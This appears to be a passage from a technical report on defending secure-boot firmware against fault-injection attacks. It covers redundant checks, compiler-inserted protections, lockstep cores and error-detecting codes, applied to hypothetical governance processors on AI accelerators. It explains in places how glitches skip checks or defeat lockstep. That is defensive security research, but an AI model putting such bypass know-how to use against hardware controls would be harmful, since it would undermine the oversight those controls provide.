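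### Deciding where to add checks

Boespflug and colleagues used Lazart to measure how much an added check helps. Their example compares two four-digit PINs in a loop. If an attacker inverts the loop condition the first time it is evaluated, the loop ends before comparing any digits, and the function reports a match. They repeated each digit comparison and added a check that the loop had run to the end.

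Lazart searched both versions for attacks with up to eight wrong branches. The original had one attack with one fault, one with two, one with three and two with four. The protected version had the same attacks, but each needed twice as many faults, because the attacker also had to defeat the added checks. One of these checks played no part in any successful attack. It could only stop the program from rejecting a correct PIN, so the developers could remove it without making the program less secure.

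Most tools add checks everywhere, which creates a lot of overhead when each check has to withstand several faults. Boespflug and colleagues propose making only one fault in each attack too difficult, since an attack works only if all its faults succeed. For a firmware updater with 44 places to attack, protecting every place against up to four faults would take 176 added checks. Protecting only the places that appeared in an attack took 96, and protecting one place per attack took 32.

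The method depends on Lazart having found every attack, so an incomplete search could leave the code vulnerable. It also covers only checks that detect a fault close to where it happens, and doesn't work for a fault that can make the program jump anywhere in the code.

### When a search finds nothing

If a symbolic search follows every path for every possible input and finds no attack with up to k faults, the result amounts to a proof of k-fault security, but only for the fault model, security property and version of the code that the tool analysed.

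Many searches are incomplete. When the conditions become too complicated, KLEE can replace a symbol with a particular value, and it may then miss attacks that need a different value. Zhou and Wang had to limit how far their tool followed some loops. Lacombe and colleagues found all 12 WooKey attack paths in 21 seconds by considering only places the program reaches once, but that search did not establish that there were no others. A simulation that finds nothing is even weaker evidence that no attack exists, because it covers only the inputs and faults somebody tried.

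Some tools can prove that parts of a program are safe. In WooKey's smart-card library, a single fault in a loop limit had made the program write past the end of a buffer. A conventional proof rules out this kind of run-time error only for fault-free runs. Lacombe and colleagues restored the vulnerable code and used Frama-C to check 384 conditions for safe memory access while allowing faults in the data. Frama-C proved 381, and the three it couldn't prove led to the known attack.

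A search of source code or intermediate code can also miss faults that appear only in machine code. Liu and colleagues tried Lazart on a small PIN program and found that it missed a fault in the instruction that loads the function's return value. They also complain that it flagged most of the program, including a return value they had protected by using very different bit patterns for success and failure. They consider an attack on that value infeasible because they assume a fault changes only one bit or byte. But electromagnetic pulses have set all 32 bits of a loaded value to 1, so Lazart's warning may be more reasonable than they suggest.

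### Six defences on the signature check

Developers commonly use six defences against the faults that these searches find. All six appear in this version of the signature check:

```
1   ok = NO;  inv = not NO;  steps = 0
2   if ok ≠ NO, reset
3   ok, inv = verify(image, signature, key)
4   if ok ≠ YES, reset
5   wait for a random time
6   if inv ≠ not YES, reset
7   if steps ≠ 3, reset
8   run image
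```

`YES` and `NO` are bit patterns that differ in many places, and `inv` should always be `ok` with every bit inverted. `verify` hashes the image, does the signature arithmetic and compares the results, adding 1 to `steps` for each. `reset` restarts the chip.

| Defence | Where | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant bit patterns | YES and NO | One bit flips in `ok` | The branch on line 4 does nothing |
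| Check repeated with different code | Lines 4 and 6 | Line 4 takes the wrong branch | The owner's key replaces the trusted key before `verify` runs |
| Step counter | Line 7 | `verify` skips the hashing and uses an old hash of a genuine image | All three steps run, but one uses wrong data |
| Value read back | Line 2 | Line 1 fails to overwrite a YES left in memory | `ok` changes after line 2 |
| Random delay | Line 5 | None, though it makes timed glitches more likely to miss | A glitch that happens to come at the right moment |
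| Safe default | Line 1 and every reset | The processor skips the call to `verify` | A fault inside `verify` makes it return YES |

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, uses **distant bit patterns**, which differ in many bits, throughout its firmware. According to OpenTitan's *hardened.h*, its values for true and false are 11 bits long and differ in eight of them. Neither is the inverse of the other, presumably so that a fault inverting every bit can't turn one into the other. A pulse that set all 32 bits of a register to 1 would produce neither value. The program must accept only the exact pattern for true, because otherwise a corrupted value could count as true.

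**Different code for the second check.** If the second check repeats the same instructions on the same data, one wrong value can defeat both. When OpenTitan compares two blocks of memory, it therefore calculates the answer in two opposite ways. For each pair of words a and b, it updates two variables:

> zeros = zeros OR (a XOR b)
>
> ones = ones AND (a XOR NOT b)

XOR gives 1 wherever two bits differ. `zeros` starts with every bit 0 and `ones` with every bit 1. Any difference between the compared words sets a bit in `zeros` and clears the same bit in `ones`. The function combines these changes into a value called `diff` and, if it accepts the match, returns true XOR `diff`. So even if an attacker gets past the tests at the end, a mismatch means the returned value no longer equals true.

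The function also checks that it has compared the expected number of words and that the two blocks have different addresses. The address check should catch a fault like the one on the SiFive chip, where a program compared the correct PIN with itself, if the wrong address reaches the check.

OpenTitan's *cfi.h*, used in its boot ROM, provides a step counter for each function. The counter goes up only if its current value matches the expected one, so the program has to carry out the steps in the right order. These counters show that the program reached each checkpoint, but not that the calculations between checkpoints were correct.

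**Reading values back.** MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers, originally wrote sensitive values without checking them. In *fih*, a later revision of MCUboot's defences, Grand added an operation that writes a value and then checks that the write worked. This is most useful for values that protect the program later, such as the initial NO, because a skipped write would otherwise go unnoticed until an attacker exploited it with a second fault.

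Trusted Firmware, an open-source firmware project for Arm processors, recommends putting random delays between repeated operations. An attacker who needs to hit both operations then has to guess when the second will happen. The delay also separates the two tests in the processor's pipeline, but only if the processor executes it. If the processor fetches the branch on line 4, the call to the delay and the test on line 6 together, a single lost fetch could remove all three, and line 7 would not detect the loss because `verify` had finished normally.

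Trusted Firmware's *tfm physical attack mitigation* advises that a result should indicate failure until a protected part of the program changes it to success. Many boot ROMs respond to a failure by entering an endless loop, but NCC Group, a security consultancy, warns that a simple glitch can break out of the loop and recommends an immediate reset. OpenTitan uses three consecutive illegal instructions, each of which causes a trap. The traps depend on the trap-vector register, so start-up code has to set that register before the first check.

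If the rest of `verify` has similar protection and the machine code matches the listing, this version stops after any single skipped instruction, wrong branch or bit flip. An owner who injects two faults can skip the tests on lines 4 and 6.

### How a compiler can remove the checks

Compilers make programs smaller and faster by removing code that has no effect, and they treat a repeated check as useless because they assume that the hardware works. Line 1 of the protected version sets `ok` to NO, and line 2 tests whether it is still NO. An ordinary optimising compiler can work out that this test always succeeds and delete it. If the compiler can analyse the body of `verify`, it may also delete the tests on lines 6 and 7. Vu and colleagues call this a constant fight with compilers.

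Even a verified compiler could delete redundant checks in the source code, and its correctness proof would still hold. CompCert's theorem guarantees that compilation preserves a program's observable behaviour, and a check that never fires in a fault-free run usually doesn't affect that behaviour.

OpenTitan prevents this with a function called `launder32`. It returns its input unchanged but passes it through an empty block of assembly code. The LLVM compiler can't analyse the block, so it has to assume that the value may have changed. A developer could write:

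```
if (launder32(ok) == YES) {
    CHECK(ok == YES);
    run(image);
}
```

The compiler can't infer anything about the original `ok` from the outer test, so it has to keep the inner one. Putting `launder32` in the inner test instead doesn't work, because the outer test then establishes that `ok` equals YES, and the compiler can replace `ok` with that constant in the inner test. The machine code still contains a second comparison, so a reviewer who only counted comparisons would miss that it compares YES with itself.

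OpenTitan warns that `launder32` comes with no guarantees and that developers must still verify the instructions in the final release. It also advises them to assume the function has no effect with any compiler other than LLVM, since GCC has analysed such assembly blocks in the past.

Another approach is to mark a variable as `volatile`. According to OpenTitan, the compiler must then assume that the variable may change in ways the program doesn't show, so it has to read the variable again each time. MCUboot uses a volatile value in its repeated checks for this reason, according to Trusted Firmware's *boot* (2020), the change that introduced them. CompCert's theorem also counts accesses to volatile variables as observable behaviour, so a compiler that satisfies the theorem has to preserve them.

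### Hardened open-source firmware

MCUboot lets developers choose how much protection to include. Arm's *TF M fault injection mitigation* (2020) reports how often it started a corrupted image during fault tests:

| Protection level | Defences | Tests | Corrupted image started | Program size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 560 | 31 (5.5%) | 25.1 kB |
| Low | Step counter and hardened failure loop | 855 | 12 (1.4%) | 25.5 kB |
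| Medium | The same, plus distant bit patterns and repeated variables and checks | 1,275 | 3 (0.2%) | 27.7 kB |

The high level adds random delays, which need a source of random numbers. At the medium level, MCUboot was about 10% larger and started a corrupted image about 23 times less often than without protection. The difference is too large to be chance, but it applies only to the faults that Arm tried. Three of those faults still worked, and an owner who found one could keep repeating it.

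eShard, a security-testing company, describes how the medium level protects sensitive values. MCUboot stores each one with a second value, calculated by XORing it with a fixed number, and checks that the two agree whenever it reads or changes them. Before comparing two sensitive values, it makes this check twice. A fault that changes only one of the stored copies should therefore cause an alarm.

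OpenTitan's boot ROM is a better model for a governance processor than MCUboot, because its designers intended it for a security chip. Caliptra is closer still in purpose. It is an open-source security block for data-centre chips, and it measures the firmware those chips start. An attestation report needs those measurements. The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists its scope as the architecture, the start-up sequences after different kinds of reset, and key derivation. It doesn't list fault resistance, though the code may still contain defences. A designer who wants to use Caliptra should ask for a fault search of the compiled ROM and not rely on the specification.

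### Proving that the checks are correct

A proof about the original four-line signature check doesn't cover the eight-line version. The new lines could make the program reject a valid image, accept an invalid one or crash. Before assessing how well the eight-line version resists faults, someone has to prove that it makes the same decisions as the original when no fault occurs.

This kind of mistake has already happened in MCUboot. aakkds reported in *FIH Profile HIGH crashes due to missing fih_delay_init() call in Zephyr main.c* that the bootloader crashed at its highest protection level because it called the random-delay code without first setting up the random-number generator. Developers can fix this on a microcontroller with rewritable firmware. If the same mistake reached the boot ROM of a governance processor designed to fail closed, every accelerator with that chip would be unusable.

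Extra code can also make a program easier to attack. Grand simplified MCUboot's defences partly because their encoding of return values had become complicated enough that it might itself be vulnerable to faults. Trusted Firmware advises developers to protect only the sensitive parts of a program, because checks everywhere make the code larger and harder to maintain.

Boespflug and colleagues show how to avoid re-proving the whole program after each change. They wrote small protected versions of common operations, such as a test or a memory read, and used Frama-C to prove that each one either gives the normal result or stops, even if one fault from a stated model hits the original operation. A developer can then replace an ordinary test with its protected version without affecting the rest of the proof.

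Their proofs also showed which defences fail against a given fault. Repeating a test protects against taking the wrong branch, but not against skipping the jump at the end of an `if` block, which makes the program run the `else` block as well. To catch that fault, the program has to record which block should run next and check the record when it enters a block. The proofs cover C code, so the developers still have to confirm that the compiler has kept the checks in the firmware.

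## Compilers that add fault protection

Developers can forget to protect a test, as they did in WooKey, and an ordinary compiler can delete the protection they add. In fault-resistant compilation, the compiler or a companion tool inserts the checks and tries to preserve them in the machine code. Developers then only have to mark the parts of the program that need protection, and can change the code later without reworking every check.

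### Preserving the meaning and preserving the protection

A supplier who says that a verified compiler protects the firmware could mean that the compiler preserves the program's meaning in fault-free runs, as CompCert's theorem guarantees, or that the machine code is k-fault secure under a stated fault model. Neither property implies the other. A compiler can preserve the program's meaning and still delete every repeated check. Conversely, a boot ROM that always stops, even for a valid image, would be very hard to exploit with faults but would not do what its source code requires.

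*Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) describes security features for CompCert. Its proofs establish that the added protections leave fault-free runs unchanged but, in the paper's words, "do not prove that these countermeasures have any effect on any attack". According to the paper, proving such an effect would require adding the attacker to the program's semantics, then showing that a program forced down the wrong branch stops before it does anything observable.

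A compiler translates a program in stages, and a later stage can weaken the protection an earlier one added. Anyone who claims that a program is protected therefore has to say at which stage the protection holds.

### Executing each instruction twice

An obvious defence against a skipped instruction is to duplicate the instruction. In *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, Moro, Heydemann and colleagues apply this to Thumb-2, a compact Arm instruction set that many microcontrollers use. Their fault model allows one skipped instruction. They repeat single instructions rather than whole functions because two calls to a function are far enough apart for an attacker to aim the same glitch at each. They argue that hitting two instructions a few clock cycles apart takes much more expensive equipment.

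Plain duplication works for idempotent instructions, which have the same effect whether the processor executes them once or twice. An instruction is idempotent if it doesn't write to any register it reads and its result doesn't depend on its own address. For example, `add r3, r1, r2` puts the sum of r1 and r2 in r3, and a second execution puts the same sum there. But `add r1, r1, r3` overwrites one of its inputs, so if r1 starts at 5 and r3 is 2, the first execution sets r1 to 7 and the second sets it to 9.

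The tool can replace that instruction with four idempotent ones, using a spare register rx:

```
1   mov rx, r1
2   mov rx, r1
3   add r1, rx, r3
4   add r1, rx, r3
```

Lines 1 and 2 each copy 5 into rx, and lines 3 and 4 each set r1 to 7. If the attacker skips any one line, its duplicate still runs, so r1 ends up as 7.

This sequence tolerates the fault without raising an alarm. That suits an honest owner, because one stray fault doesn't halt the accelerator, but it also means a failed attack leaves no trace for an inspector to find.

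Comparisons and branches are idempotent too, so line 2 of the original signature check would become:

```
2a   compare ok with 0
2b   compare ok with 0
2c   if equal, go to line 4
2d   if equal, go to line 4
```

The owner now has to skip both branches to run his image. Flipping a bit in `ok` still works, because all four instructions depend on the same copy of it.

Some instructions need longer replacements. A function call jumps to the function and stores the return address, so duplicating it would run the function twice. Moro and colleagues split the call into separate steps and duplicate each, which takes six instructions. The longest replacement, for an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a 64-bit total, has 14 instructions and uses four extra registers.

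The method fails for instructions that both read and write the processor's flags, if later code needs the flags they write. Flags are single bits that record facts about recent results, such as whether an addition produced a carry. If the processor executes an add-with-carry twice, the second addition uses the carry from the first. The replacement sequence can save the old flags and restore them before the second addition, but if the attacker then skips that addition, the sum is right and the flags are out of date.

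This exception could matter in secure boot, where signature checks work on very large numbers. Programs usually add these one word at a time, passing the carry from each addition to the next. Moro and colleagues were able to replace every instruction in their test programs, but those programs did encryption and hashing, which have less use for such long additions.

They also found no general replacement for instructions that control coprocessors or synchronise with external systems. Developers have to stop the compiler from using these instructions or protect them another way. Writes to devices also need care, because the method treats a write to memory as idempotent and its proof requires only that the write happens at least once. If a hardware usage counter goes up by one at every write, the duplicated instruction would count each job twice.

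Moro and colleagues proved each replacement correct with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. It ran the original instruction without faults and the replacement with at most one skipped instruction, starting both from the same register values and flags. It then checked that both always finish and leave the same values in every register and flag still in use. Each replacement ends in the state the next one starts from, so the separate proofs cover a whole program. They also cover several skips in one run, as long as no two fall in the same replacement sequence.

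The model checker used 4-bit registers, although the real ones have 32 bits. Larger registers gave the same results, but checking the slowest instruction took 29 hours with 16 bits, and the tool could not handle every instruction with more than 24. A duplicated addition that tolerates a skip with 16-bit registers probably also tolerates one with 32. The fault model is a bigger worry, because Yuce and colleagues defeated this protection with a single glitch that disturbed two instructions in the pipeline at once.

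### Counting the statements of a C program

In *Formally verified software countermeasures for control-flow integrity of smart card C code*, Heydemann, Lalande and Berthomé (2019) consider a fault that makes the program jump to another C statement, forwards or backwards. This can happen when a glitch turns an instruction into a jump or changes the destination of an existing one. Their fault model also includes conditional branches that go the wrong way.

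Their tool rewrites the C source and puts a check of a step counter between statements. Part of a firmware version check might then look like this:

```
1   if cnt ≠ 10, stop; otherwise cnt = 11
2   minimum = stored version number
3   if cnt ≠ 11, stop; otherwise cnt = 12
4   ok = (image version ≥ minimum)
5   if cnt ≠ 12, stop; otherwise cnt = 13
```

If a fault makes the program jump from the start of line 2 to line 5, the counter is still 11, so line 5 stops the program. If the program jumps only to line 3, the counter has the value that line 3 checks for, and the program continues with whatever `minimum` contained before. If that was 0, the program accepts outdated firmware. The method therefore guarantees detection only when a jump skips at least two statements.

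Each function has its own counter, which the calling function checks when the call returns. If the owner skips the call to `verify`, the counter for `verify` never reaches its final value and the program stops.

For an `if` statement, the tool stores the value of the condition and checks afterwards that the program took the matching branch. For the signature check, that would be too late, because if the owner skips the branch, the program starts his image and never reaches the tool's check. A boot ROM with this protection would have to finish the `if` statement and the tool's check before starting any image. The counters also don't protect data. If `ok` changes before the test, the stored condition and the branch are both wrong but still match.

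Heydemann and colleagues formally verified that their counters catch any jump over two or more statements, provided only one fault occurs per run. They assume a single fault because a second one shortly afterwards would require extra equipment, such as another laser. But Verimag's *Security counter-measures in a certified optimizing compiler*, a research project description, points out that certification schemes such as Common Criteria already require protection against multiple faults.

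Heydemann and colleagues protect the source code because smart-card evaluators review source code and rely on a certified compiler to translate it. If the compiler added the protection, somebody would have to certify the modified compiler or review its output. However, protecting the source means that the proof holds only for the C code, and an optimising compiler may delete the checks. They also simulated jumps between assembly instructions and found attacks much harder on the protected programs. This is useful evidence for the compiled programs they tested, but another compiler or optimisation setting could give a different result.

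### Control-flow checks inside CompCert

In *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection*, Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025) extended the verified compiler CompCert with two known methods of checking control flow, the order in which a program executes its instructions. Both protections work on RTL (register transfer language), an intermediate form that CompCert uses.

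CompCert's RTL represents a program, though chip designers use the same abbreviation for a description of a circuit. According to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code motion*, the state of an RTL program consists essentially of a position in the program and the contents of the registers and memory. A proof about CompCert's RTL does not involve the processor's circuits.

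*The CompCert verified compiler* (2024), the documentation for the extended version, identifies both methods as forms of an older scheme called SWIFT. It divides the program into basic blocks, stretches of code that the processor enters only at the beginning and leaves only at the end. Each block has a number, and a register g holds the number of the current block. Before the program leaves block A for block B, it calculates

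> d = A XOR B

When block B starts, it replaces g with g XOR d and stops the program unless the result is B.

Suppose the signature check makes its decision in block 5, which leads to block 3 to run the image or block 9 to stop. The signature is invalid, so the program calculates d = 5 XOR 9 = 12 in preparation for stopping. The owner then makes the processor skip the branch, and it enters block 3. There the program calculates 5 XOR 12 = 9, which doesn't match the block's number, so it stops before the image starts. SWIFT tests the condition once to choose d and again to choose the branch, so if one test goes wrong, d and the branch select different blocks.

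Pesin and colleagues proved that these checks don't change the program's observable behaviour in a fault-free run. They also added faults to the semantics of RTL and proved that the program either catches each modelled attack or shows no observable effect from it. Observable behaviour in CompCert doesn't include execution time, so an attack that only delays the program counts as harmless. A governance processor that must send a stop command on time would need a separate guarantee about timing.

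The compiler also offers load duplication, which reads a value from memory twice to catch a corrupted read. The documentation lists a proof that this preserves the program's meaning, but no proof that it stops attacks. A supplier who used all three protections could truthfully say they came from a verified compiler, even though only two have a proven effect on faults.

The proof about attacks covers RTL, one of the compiler's intermediate languages, but not the final machine code. An RTL program can use any number of registers. A later stage assigns its values to the processor's real registers and puts the rest in memory. This adds loads and stores, and the proof doesn't cover faults that the owner injects into them. CompCert's main theorem doesn't cover these faults either, because it applies only to fault-free runs.

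Later optimisations could also remove the checks. The compiler can prevent this by inserting opaque copies, which are instructions that copy a value and that the optimiser must leave unchanged. According to the documentation, only the checks that span several functions currently have this safeguard.

Pesin and colleagues also used Lazart to search the protected programs for attacks. They used an experimental, unverified version of the compiler to export a second intermediate form, BTL, to the form that Lazart analyses. The search is a useful check on the proofs, but it too examines the program before it becomes machine code.

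### Adding a checksum to the processor

Many processors fetch code in fixed-size pieces that don't always line up with instruction boundaries. A RISC-V processor, for example, may fetch 4 bytes at a time while its instructions are 2 or 4 bytes long. Michelland and colleagues protect against a fetch skip, in which a clock glitch makes the processor lose 4 bytes of code or use the same 4 bytes again.

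*Secure compilation with the compiler, not against* (Michelland, 2025) gives an example in which a 4-byte load follows a 2-byte addition. The first fetch contains the addition and the first half of the load. If a glitch removes this fetch, the processor decodes the second half of the load as an instruction that adds 1 to an unrelated register. A model that allows only skipped instructions can't represent this fault, because the original program doesn't contain that instruction.

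One protection scheme changes the compiler, the linker and the processor. While the processor executes a basic block, a new circuit calculates a checksum of the block's instructions. Before each jump, the compiler adds a special instruction that compares this checksum with a stored one and stops the program if they differ. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces of a program and assigns their addresses, calculates the stored checksums because some instructions contain addresses that only it can fill in.

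For a block of code words w₁, w₂ and w₃, the linker stores the checksum h(w₁, w₂, w₃). If a glitch removes w₂, the processor calculates h(w₁, w₃), which does not match the stored checksum. Michelland and colleagues proved that after any single fetch skip or repeat, the program stops or crashes by the end of the block.

A few wrong instructions may run before a check raises an alarm. If one of them makes an interlock let data into the accelerator, the alarm comes too late to keep the data out. Developers would have to put a check directly before any command that lets data in.

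If there are several faults, the proof guarantees detection only if no checksums collide, according to *Fetch Skips Hardening*, the published code for the scheme. A collision occurs when the faulty instructions happen to have the same checksum as the correct ones. An owner with the machine code could search for collisions on an ordinary computer before injecting any faults, but he would still need to find one that helped him and that his equipment could produce.

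The researchers tested the tools by simulating fetch skips in a set of benchmark programs. In one program, 1,722 faults hit executed code. The checksum caught 1,543 of them and the other 179 crashed the program, so the program never finished after any of these faults. The tests used an emulator with the checksum circuit added, so they check that the tools follow the design. They can't show how a real checksum circuit would behave if the same glitch disturbed it.

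The scheme also doesn't protect against faults in data. If the owner flips a bit in `ok`, the processor still executes exactly the instructions it fetched, so the checksum is correct. Michelland adds that the proof doesn't address data leaks, missed deadlines or attacks meant only to stop the program.

### Keeping the protection through later stages

Adding protection near the end of compilation leaves fewer stages that could remove it. CompaSeC (Geier and Auer, 2023) does this by combining existing defences against skipped instructions in the final part of the LLVM compiler, where the program already consists of RISC-V instructions. But this late form contains much less information about what each value means. A tool may detect a register and a branch but not that they control whether an image is accepted.

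*SecSwift a Compiler Based Framework for Software Countermeasures in Cybersecurity*, presented at a compiler conference in 2026, divides the work between the early, middle and late parts of LLVM. It protects control flow and data. Its developers tested it by simulating faults at the level of machine instructions, which is closer to the final program than the RTL proof, but these tests don't prove that the protection works.

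Michelland is developing Tracing LLVM, which lets developers mark a variable in the source code and follow it through the compiler. If a program represents "accept" and "reject" by two bit patterns that differ in many bits, an optimiser may replace them with 1 and 0 because the variable has only two possible values. Marking the variable forces the compiler to write the patterns exactly as they appear in the source.

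Michelland used the tool to build a PIN check with repeated loads and a step counter, both specified in the source code. The compiler also kept the sensitive data in registers and cleared those registers at the end of the function, which is hard to control from C. In June 2025 he described these as first experiments, so the tool is not yet a proven way to preserve protection.

The safest course for a boot ROM is to examine the finished machine code as well, whichever compiler produced it. Developers can run a fault search on the code or prove properties of it directly with a tool such as LAPSE. Boot ROM code is short and fixed, so they need to do this only once for each chip version.

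### What the protection costs

| Protection | Programs | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated instructions | AES encryption, two versions | 114% and 186% |
| Duplicated instructions | SHA-0 hash function | 123% |
| Duplicated instructions, last two rounds only | AES encryption | 19% |
| Step counters in C, x86 processor | Three cryptographic programs | 41% to 138% |
| Step counters in C, Arm processor | Three cryptographic programs | 45% to 217% |
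| Checksum in the processor | Benchmark programs, simulated | About 10% |

The duplication figures come from Moro and colleagues, the step-counter figures from Heydemann and colleagues, and the checksum figure from Michelland. The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each method protects against different faults and the researchers used different programs and processors.

The checksum is fast because the processor calculates it while executing the program. The 10% figure is somewhat uncertain, though. When the researchers rebuilt the test programs for publication, the unprotected versions ran more slowly in the simulator than before, by 12.2% in one comparison, and they could not find the cause. This made the slowdown from the protection look smaller, so the original figure is the more conservative estimate.

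Code size may matter more than speed in a boot ROM. Duplicating every instruction made the test programs 2.8 to 3 times as large, and Michelland gives a factor of 2.5 for the checksum scheme. Protecting only the last two rounds of AES saved time but made the program 3.8 times as large, probably because it needed both protected and unprotected copies of the same code. Partial protection therefore doesn't always save space, so the size of the resulting program is worth measuring.

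For a governance processor, the extra time would often be acceptable. If a signature check takes 50 milliseconds without protection, even tripling that adds only a tenth of a second to a start-up that may happen once in several weeks. Code that runs all the time, such as the code an interlock uses to decide about each piece of data, has much less time to spare. Pesin and colleagues let developers mark individual functions and loads for protection, which limits the overhead, but any function a developer forgets to mark gets no control-flow checks.

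Using CompCert also makes programs slower, because it optimises them less than the usual compilers do. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code motion* mentions that developers adapted seL4 so that CompCert could compile it, but the resulting code was too slow. Slower code would probably be acceptable in a small boot ROM. The checksum scheme avoids most of the delay, but it requires a modified processor, so a company that buys a finished processor design can't add it with a new compiler alone.

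## Protecting the processor in hardware

Every check that a developer or compiler adds to the firmware runs on the same processor that the owner is disturbing. One glitch can skip both a check and the instruction it protects, and a fault in the program counter can make the processor jump past all the checks. Additional hardware can catch or prevent some of these faults. A second core can repeat the work, error-detecting codes can reveal changed data, sensors can detect the disturbance, and an enclosure can keep the owner's equipment away from the chip.

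### Two cores in lockstep

In lockstep, two cores run the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. Suppose the owner makes one core skip the branch on line 2 of the original signature check. That core requests line 3 from memory while the other requests line 4, so the circuit raises an alarm. With only two cores, the comparison doesn't show which one is right, so the chip can't safely carry on.

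A voltage dip reaches both cores. If both are executing the same branch when it does, they may both skip it, and their outputs will still match. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) explains the usual remedy, which is to run one core slightly behind the other so that they are never in the same state. A dip that hits the first core at the branch then hits the second at an earlier instruction, so the two produce different errors.

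OpenTitan's processor, a small RISC-V core called Ibex, is paired with a second "shadow" core. Ibex's developer, lowRISC, describes the shadow core as a defence against fault injection. According to Ibex's *Security Features*, the shadow core receives a delayed copy of every input, and the hardware compares its outputs with a delayed copy of the main core's outputs.

The delay between the two cores is short. *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) gives a typical delay of one or two clock cycles. CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)*, which describes the lockstep that Caliptra 2.0 requires for its VeeR EL2 core, allows two to four. On the SiFive chip that Boulifa and colleagues tested, one glitch could disturb seven instructions in a row, so a similar glitch might reach the same branch in both cores. To escape detection, it would have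 to cause the same error in both, which is much less likely than an error in one, but the owner can repeat the attack many times.

A longer delay also has a drawback, because the main core's outputs leave before the comparator has checked them. If one of those outputs makes the interlock let data into the accelerator, the alarm comes a few cycles late. Such commands should wait until the shadow core catches up.

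VeeR EL2 can also compare registers directly, including the program counter and the trap-vector register, because a wrong value may take time to affect an output. However, lockstep is off by default on this core, and entering debug mode switches it off until the next reset. An owner who used a fault to open the debug port would therefore remove this protection.

Car chips with the highest safety rating mostly rely on lockstep to catch random errors. Ramiro Pareja and Nils Wiersma (2017) tested several such chips from different makers and found that lockstep alone did not prevent fault injection. On one chip, they unlocked the debug port. They report in their paper on the work that each attack took about a week to prepare and less than an hour to repeat. A safety certificate is therefore poor evidence that a chip resists glitching, because an attacker can time errors to do the most damage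 instead of leaving them to chance.

### What the two cores share

The comparator can detect a fault only if it makes the cores differ. Several parts of the chip serve both.

| Shared part | How a fault there escapes lockstep | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and power | One disturbance causes the same error in both cores | A delay between the cores; glitch detectors |
| Comparator | A second fault suppresses the alarm | Duplicated comparators; an alarm signal that uses several wires |
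| Memory | Both cores receive the same wrong value | Error-detecting codes |
| Fuses | Both cores obey the same wrong setting | Protection from the fuse to the circuit that enforces the setting |

In *SYNFI*, Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022) examined the comparator in the Ibex design gate by gate. They assumed that an attacker had already changed a bit in the main core's program counter, then simulated 111 single faults in the comparison logic, seven of which suppressed the alarm. To exploit one of these faults, an attacker would need to hit two small targets at nearly the same time, which is more realistic with lasers than with a voltage dip.

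Fuse settings are exposed to faults on their way to the circuits that use them. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) showed on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, that a chip may fail to enforce a security policy even when the policy is stored in a fault-resistant form.

### Three processors and a vote

With three processors, the chip can follow the majority and keep running when one fails. Suppose each processor is out of action a fraction q of the time, independently of the others. If two processors must agree before the accelerator may run, the accelerator stops for a fraction

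> 1 − (1 − q)² ≈ 2q

of the time. If any two of three are enough, it stops for only

> 3q² − 2q³

If each processor independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, a pair that stops when its processors disagree has about a 0.2% chance of failing, while three processors that take a majority vote have about a 0.0003% chance. The third processor makes the system far more reliable, but it adds no security against injected faults, because the owner has to corrupt two processors in either design. It may even help the owner, because the vote hides failed attempts unless the hardware records each disagreement.

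Petrie and Aarne suggest that several guarantee processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions while the device compares their outputs, taking a majority vote if there are three. But they worry that adding processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the accelerator. With two processors, the compromised one can do this by producing a different output. A vote among three prevents this, but an owner who controls the compromised processor needs to glitch only one of the others to win the vote.

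Processors from different makers would resemble loosely coupled lockstep, in which each processor runs on its own clock and from its own memory, and the hardware compares results instead of individual signals. This needs more memory and can take longer to detect an error. It has a large advantage against glitching if the processors also have separate power supplies, because two different designs are unlikely to reach the same decision at the same instant or to fail in the same way.

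The designer then has to decide where to compare the results. For attestation, each processor could sign its own report and the inspector could compare them, so the owner would have no comparator to attack. Enforcement decisions have to be made on the device. The designer could put two interlocks in series, each controlled by a different processor, so that data reaches the accelerator only if both let it through. That would avoid a shared comparator but add delay to the data path. The processors would also need to agree on the time, or an honest owner's licence could expire on one before the other.

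### Error-detecting codes

Two cores that read the same corrupted word from memory will agree about it. To catch this, the hardware stores a few extra bits with each word and checks them when it reads the word back. The simplest code adds one parity bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. For the data 1011, which has three ones, the parity bit is 1:

```
stored word          1011 1   four ones     accepted
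one bit flipped      1001 1   three ones    rejected
two bits flipped     1101 1   four ones     accepted as 1101
```

Parity misses any even number of flipped bits. Stronger codes use more check bits so that valid words differ in more places. If any two valid words differ in at least d places (d = 2 for parity), the code detects every change of up to d − 1 bits.

Some codes can also correct errors, which is useful in ordinary memory but risky against fault injection. A code with d = 3 can repair one flipped bit, but if two bits flipped, the repair may produce a different valid word and hide the attack. When Ibex detects an error in its registers, it raises an alarm instead of correcting it.

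An error-detecting code's guarantees depend on how many bits change, and a strong pulse may change most of a word. If the resulting word is effectively random, a code with seven check bits accepts it about one time in 128. If the pulse sets every bit to 1, as Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues observed, the code detects the fault only if a word of all ones is invalid. Designers should choose a code in which neither all ones nor all zeros is valid.

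An error-detecting code can miss a fault that changes the address inside the memory, because the processor then receives an intact word from the wrong place. Ibex reduces this risk in its instruction cache, a small fast store for recently used code, by XORing part of the address into each word. When the cache reads a word, it XORs out the address it expected, so a word from elsewhere will usually fail the check. This doesn't help if the program itself supplies the wrong address.

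Similarly, a fault can write a valid word to the wrong register. According to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*, the chip therefore checks that its control signals never select more than one register for writing. Ibex saves space by keeping the register values in the main core and their check bits in the shadow core.

On buses, the wires that carry data between parts of the chip, the check bits travel with the data. If the bits don't match the data, Ibex does not store the value and raises an alarm. The CV32E40S, another open-source core, protects its bus with parity and checksums in much the same way, according to the *Xsecure extension* section of its user manual.

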